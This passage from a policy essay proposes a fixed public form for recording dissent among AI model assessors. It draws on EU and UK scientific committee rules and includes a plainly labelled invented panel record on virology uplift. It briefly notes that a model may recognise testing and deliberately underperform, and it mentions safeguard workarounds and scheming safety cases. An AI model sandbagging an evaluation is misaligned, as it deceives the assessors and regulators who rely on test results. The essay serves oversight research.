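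The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to take back. But it also lets OpenAI keep its employees' disagreement out of the report even when Apollo believes their account. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not that its staff had objected.

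## The case for publishing disagreement in a fixed form

AI companies and their assessors currently negotiate, case by case, what to tell the public about a disagreement. A regulator could instead set the same terms for everyone in advance. Supporters of this approach think the form of disclosure matters more than the amount. They would publish any dissent that could affect the decision, with the reasons for it, the number of assessors on each side and the decision-maker's answer. Drafts and discussions could stay private.

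The vote count, the critic's reasons and the reply are each easy to misread without the others. A vote count gives no reasons, and a critic's reasons don't show how many colleagues disagreed. If the reply is published a month after the objection, many people who read the objection will never see the reply.

None of the AI rules so far requires all of this, but the rules for scientific committees on food and medicine come closer. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires the EU's food safety panels to record minority opinions, but leaves the procedure to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2020) requires a dissenting panel member to give supporting arguments, identify the disputed part of the opinion and sign the objection. The member must explain it to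 the panel no later than the meeting when the panel votes. The panel then discusses it, and the published minutes include the panel's comments. This is close to the fixed form, but the reply comes from the panel rather than from the officials who act on its advice.

### Names

Other EU bodies name dissenters. The European Medicines Agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) require this for opinions on drugs, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1514 of 7 August 2015 on establishing Scientific Committees* (2024) applies a similar rule, with limited exceptions, to its advisers on health and consumer safety. Britain's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) calls for a record of the majority and minority positions, the reasons for each and the remaining uncertainties, but omits names unless the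 members ask for them. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Good practice guidelines for Science Advisory Committees*, however, let a committee attach a minority report with its supporters' names.

Readers can use a name to check whether a dissenter knows the subject, has a financial interest or habitually objects, but anonymity may encourage people to speak up. COC/COM/COT's *Code of practice* (2026), for three British committees on toxic chemicals, keeps most names out of the minutes and bars observers from recording meetings because recording "might inhibit free discussion". EFSA keeps what members say in discussion confidential but requires dissenters to sign their minority opinions.

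Hiding a dissenting employee's name from the public does little to protect them if their boss already knows it. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained mostly about managers, not publicity. British principles let scientific advisers contradict government policy in public, but they don't cover advisers whom the government employs. Many AI assessors are in a similar position because they work for the developer. It might be sensible for outside assessors to sign their dissents and for the record to identify dissenting employees only by their jobs. An outside body could keep the employees' names and check later for retaliation.

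### Timing

EFSA's deadline gives colleagues a chance to answer an objection or change their minds before they vote. British committees normally publish advice when they give it to the government, so the public can read a minority view before a minister decides. Early publication lets outsiders supply missing evidence, but it gives a company time to lobby against the finding.

The decision-maker could instead receive the dissent in private, write an answer and publish both with the decision. Outsiders would then lose their chance to intervene before the decision. That loss is tolerable if the company can withdraw the model later, but much harder to accept if anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall the copies. The decision-maker should therefore publish dissents about downloadable models before deciding.

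Any delay in publication needs a limit. The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* tells committees that postpone publication to agree on a realistic deadline. No such deadline applied when Michael Peck asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to publish his opinion on Diablo Canyon.

### Which disputes to publish

The British code covers any "significant diversity of opinion". EFSA has no test of importance, but dissenters have to argue their case. For AI, an obvious test is whether the decision or a safeguard would change if the dissenter were right.

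That test alone is too narrow. METR's objection to Anthropic's analysis of automated research would have failed it because METR still accepted the risk rating, but the objection mattered for the next model. An objection should therefore also qualify if it concerns a step the official argument depends on.

The dissenter should decide whether the objection meets the test. Otherwise, the majority could dismiss it as unimportant for the same reason they think it's wrong. The majority could still explain in their reply why they think the objection doesn't matter.

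### Numbers or words

Suppose four assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and a fifth puts it at 20%. A published range of 1–20% hides that four of them agree. Publishing all five estimates avoids that, and the SSHAC procedure for earthquake hazards shows how to collect them carefully. But an assessor who thinks the panel ran the wrong test, or that it accepts too much risk, has to explain that in words.

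Dissenters could state on the form what kind of disagreement they have. Under the British code, committees that offer several options are already expected to distinguish between different interpretations of the evidence, uncertainty in the evidence itself, and social, ethical or economic considerations. Readers would then know whether more research could help resolve the disagreement.

Institutions that disagree could write a joint statement. If one of the European Commission's scientific committees substantively disagrees with another EU body, the Commission can ask them to resolve the disagreement or write a public document setting out the disputed issues and the uncertainties in the data. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic could have done something similar after the Mythos 5 incident, instead of leaving readers to compare two separate analyses.

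### Redaction

Whoever made the decision shouldn't have the final say on redacting criticism of it. The Food Standards Agency wants its committees to withhold as little material as possible, explain why they are withholding it and commit to publishing it later where they can. A fixed form could also list facts that nobody may remove, such as the vote, the general subject of the objection and whether the dissenter thinks the redacted material matters.

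### An invented record

The panel, model and figures in this record are invented. In it, five assessors had to judge whether the model gives a novice serious help with growing a dangerous virus.

| Item | Public record |
|---|---|
| Test | The panel counts help as serious if the model solves at least 25 of 50 laboratory problems, about as many as a trained technician. |
| Finding | No serious help, by four votes to one. |
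| Majority's reasons | The model solved 14 problems. Many of its wrong answers would have ruined the experiment. |
| Dissent | The tests drew out too little of the model's ability. The testers gave it no laboratory software and stopped it after ten minutes. With the software and two hours, it solved six of ten problems. |
| Disputed step | The majority assumes that 14 is close to the model's best score. |
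| Evidence that would resolve it | An outside team will repeat all 50 problems with the software and two hours for each. If the model solves 25 or more, the majority will accept the dissent. If it solves 19 or fewer, the dissenter will withdraw it. Otherwise the panel will vote again. |
| Company's answer | Ten problems are too few to stop the release but enough to justify a retest. We will block virology questions until the panel has reviewed the result. |
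| Withheld | The problems and the software settings. The dissenter agrees that readers can follow the objection without them. |
| Review date | Six weeks after release. If the retest isn't finished, we will accept no new customers until it is. |

Both sides have a reasonable case. By a standard calculation, six successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%, so the model might fall well short of a technician or do much better. All four assessors in the majority relied on the same test, and if the testers ran it badly, all four could be wrong. The four-to-one vote therefore doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the majority is right.

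Under the British code, committees should indicate, where appropriate, what new information would prompt a review. The invented record goes further by fixing the scores in advance, which makes it harder for either side to explain away a result it dislikes. Its rule about new customers also makes delay costly for the company, which could otherwise keep selling the model while it put off the retest.

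### How AI assessment differs

EFSA's management board appoints its panel members, so they don't need an invitation from a food company. An outside reviewer of an AI model usually depends on the developer for access, and one who dissents may not get it again. Reviewers also often sign nondisclosure agreements, as METR did with Anthropic. The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* treats such agreements as a "last resort" and calls for a published register of the number each committee has issued. A developer could reduce the pressure on reviewers by agreeing to the form for publishing disagreement before the review starts and letting somebody else choose the reviewers. The record should also state what each assessor was able to examine.

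Reviewers may also influence one another. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers assess some questions alone before they see the developer's answers or talk to colleagues. A panel could publish its vote from before the discussion alongside its final vote. This would show readers whether the balance had shifted without revealing what anyone had said.

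An AI assessor may also have to describe something dangerous to support a claim. If the dissenter in the invented record had found a way around the model's safeguards, publishing the method would help people misuse the model. Nuclear regulators keep security secrets too, but an AI user may need only a few lines of text to repeat the method.

One solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report details of training only to governments, but share information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. They concede that these two kinds of information overlap. Under a similar arrangement for dissent, anyone could read the short record on a public website, trusted experts could read the full argument, and only a government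 agency could see the dangerous method. The agency would need the technical skill to understand the method and enough security to protect it.

Tests of AI models have another weakness because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested. If the model in the invented record solved 30 problems in the retest, that would show it had the ability, unless it had cheated. A score of 10 would be less conclusive, since the model might have deliberately done badly. The commitment in the record to withdraw the dissent after a low score therefore works only if the dissenter believes the model tried.

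A dissenter should be allowed to write that no available test would settle the matter. Dissenters could say this about every new model, but the company would still have to explain why it accepts the remaining doubt. The panel could schedule the next review for when researchers have a better test, and set a deadline for the review in case they don't.

Speed is also a problem. The European Medicines Agency committee usually meets once a month and circulates its papers at least two weeks ahead. AI companies release models every few months, and the part-time review of DeepMind's safety case took about that long. The same six people could have put in those hours in under three weeks if they had worked full time, although some of the work might not have gone any faster. A fixed form could save more time by letting reviewers concentrate on the disputed steps.

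A company might also release a new model before anyone has resolved the dissent about the old one. An objection to how the company tests its models probably applies to the new model too, so it should stay on the record until somebody answers it. Otherwise, the company could escape criticism by releasing models faster than reviewers can examine them.

The hardest difference to fix is that AI models often don't need a regulator's approval. If fewer than half of the European Medicines Agency committee's voting members support a new drug, the committee's opinion is automatically negative. An AI company could release a model even if its own assessors voted five to nothing against it. British ministers who are inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and the government should explain its decision publicly. An AI company could promise to do the same, but unless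 a law made the promise binding, the company could stop whenever the answers became embarrassing.

### How the form could fail

Assessors who know that reporters and lawyers will read their dissents may write for those readers. A sentence such as "the tests drew out too little of the model's ability" is easy to quote without the vote or the other assessors' reply. Requiring dissenters to identify the disputed step and say what evidence would resolve the dispute leaves less room for slogans. People can still quote selectively, but the other assessors can at least point to the rest of the page.

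Companies may also learn to fill in the form without thinking about the risk. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case warn that a safety case builds understanding only if people don't treat it as "a compliance deliverable". The same could happen to dissents, especially if a company assigns somebody to write one every time. A decision-maker could answer each objection with "we considered this and disagree", and a regulator would find it easier to check that an answer exists than to judge whether it is good.

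The form might also direct assessors towards the developer's argument and away from dangers that argument omits. The online essay *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* prefers a report that collects the evidence of risk and discusses the biggest problems with a company's practices. Its author expects that emphasizing safety cases instead would make employees less likely to look for such evidence. A dissenter who must identify a disputed step has nowhere to object to something the developer never mentioned, so the form should have a separate space for omissions.

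The threshold also tempts managers to talk employees out of dissenting. A manager who can't stop an employee from publishing a dissent might persuade them that the problem is minor, or promise to fix it if they leave it out. Sometimes this would be good, because the company would fix the problem. But an employee who wants a promotion may agree too easily. It is especially easy to discourage people from using optional procedures, and scientists have hardly ever used the IPCC's provision for minority reports.

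A company could publish how many objections assessors raised before the decision, and how many were settled or withdrawn, without describing them. Readers would then know how much had changed in private, as things did in METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. An outside auditor could read a sample to check that the withdrawn objections were minor or resolved. The count would still miss any objection that a manager talked someone out of writing down, so the auditor would also need to survey staff in confidence.
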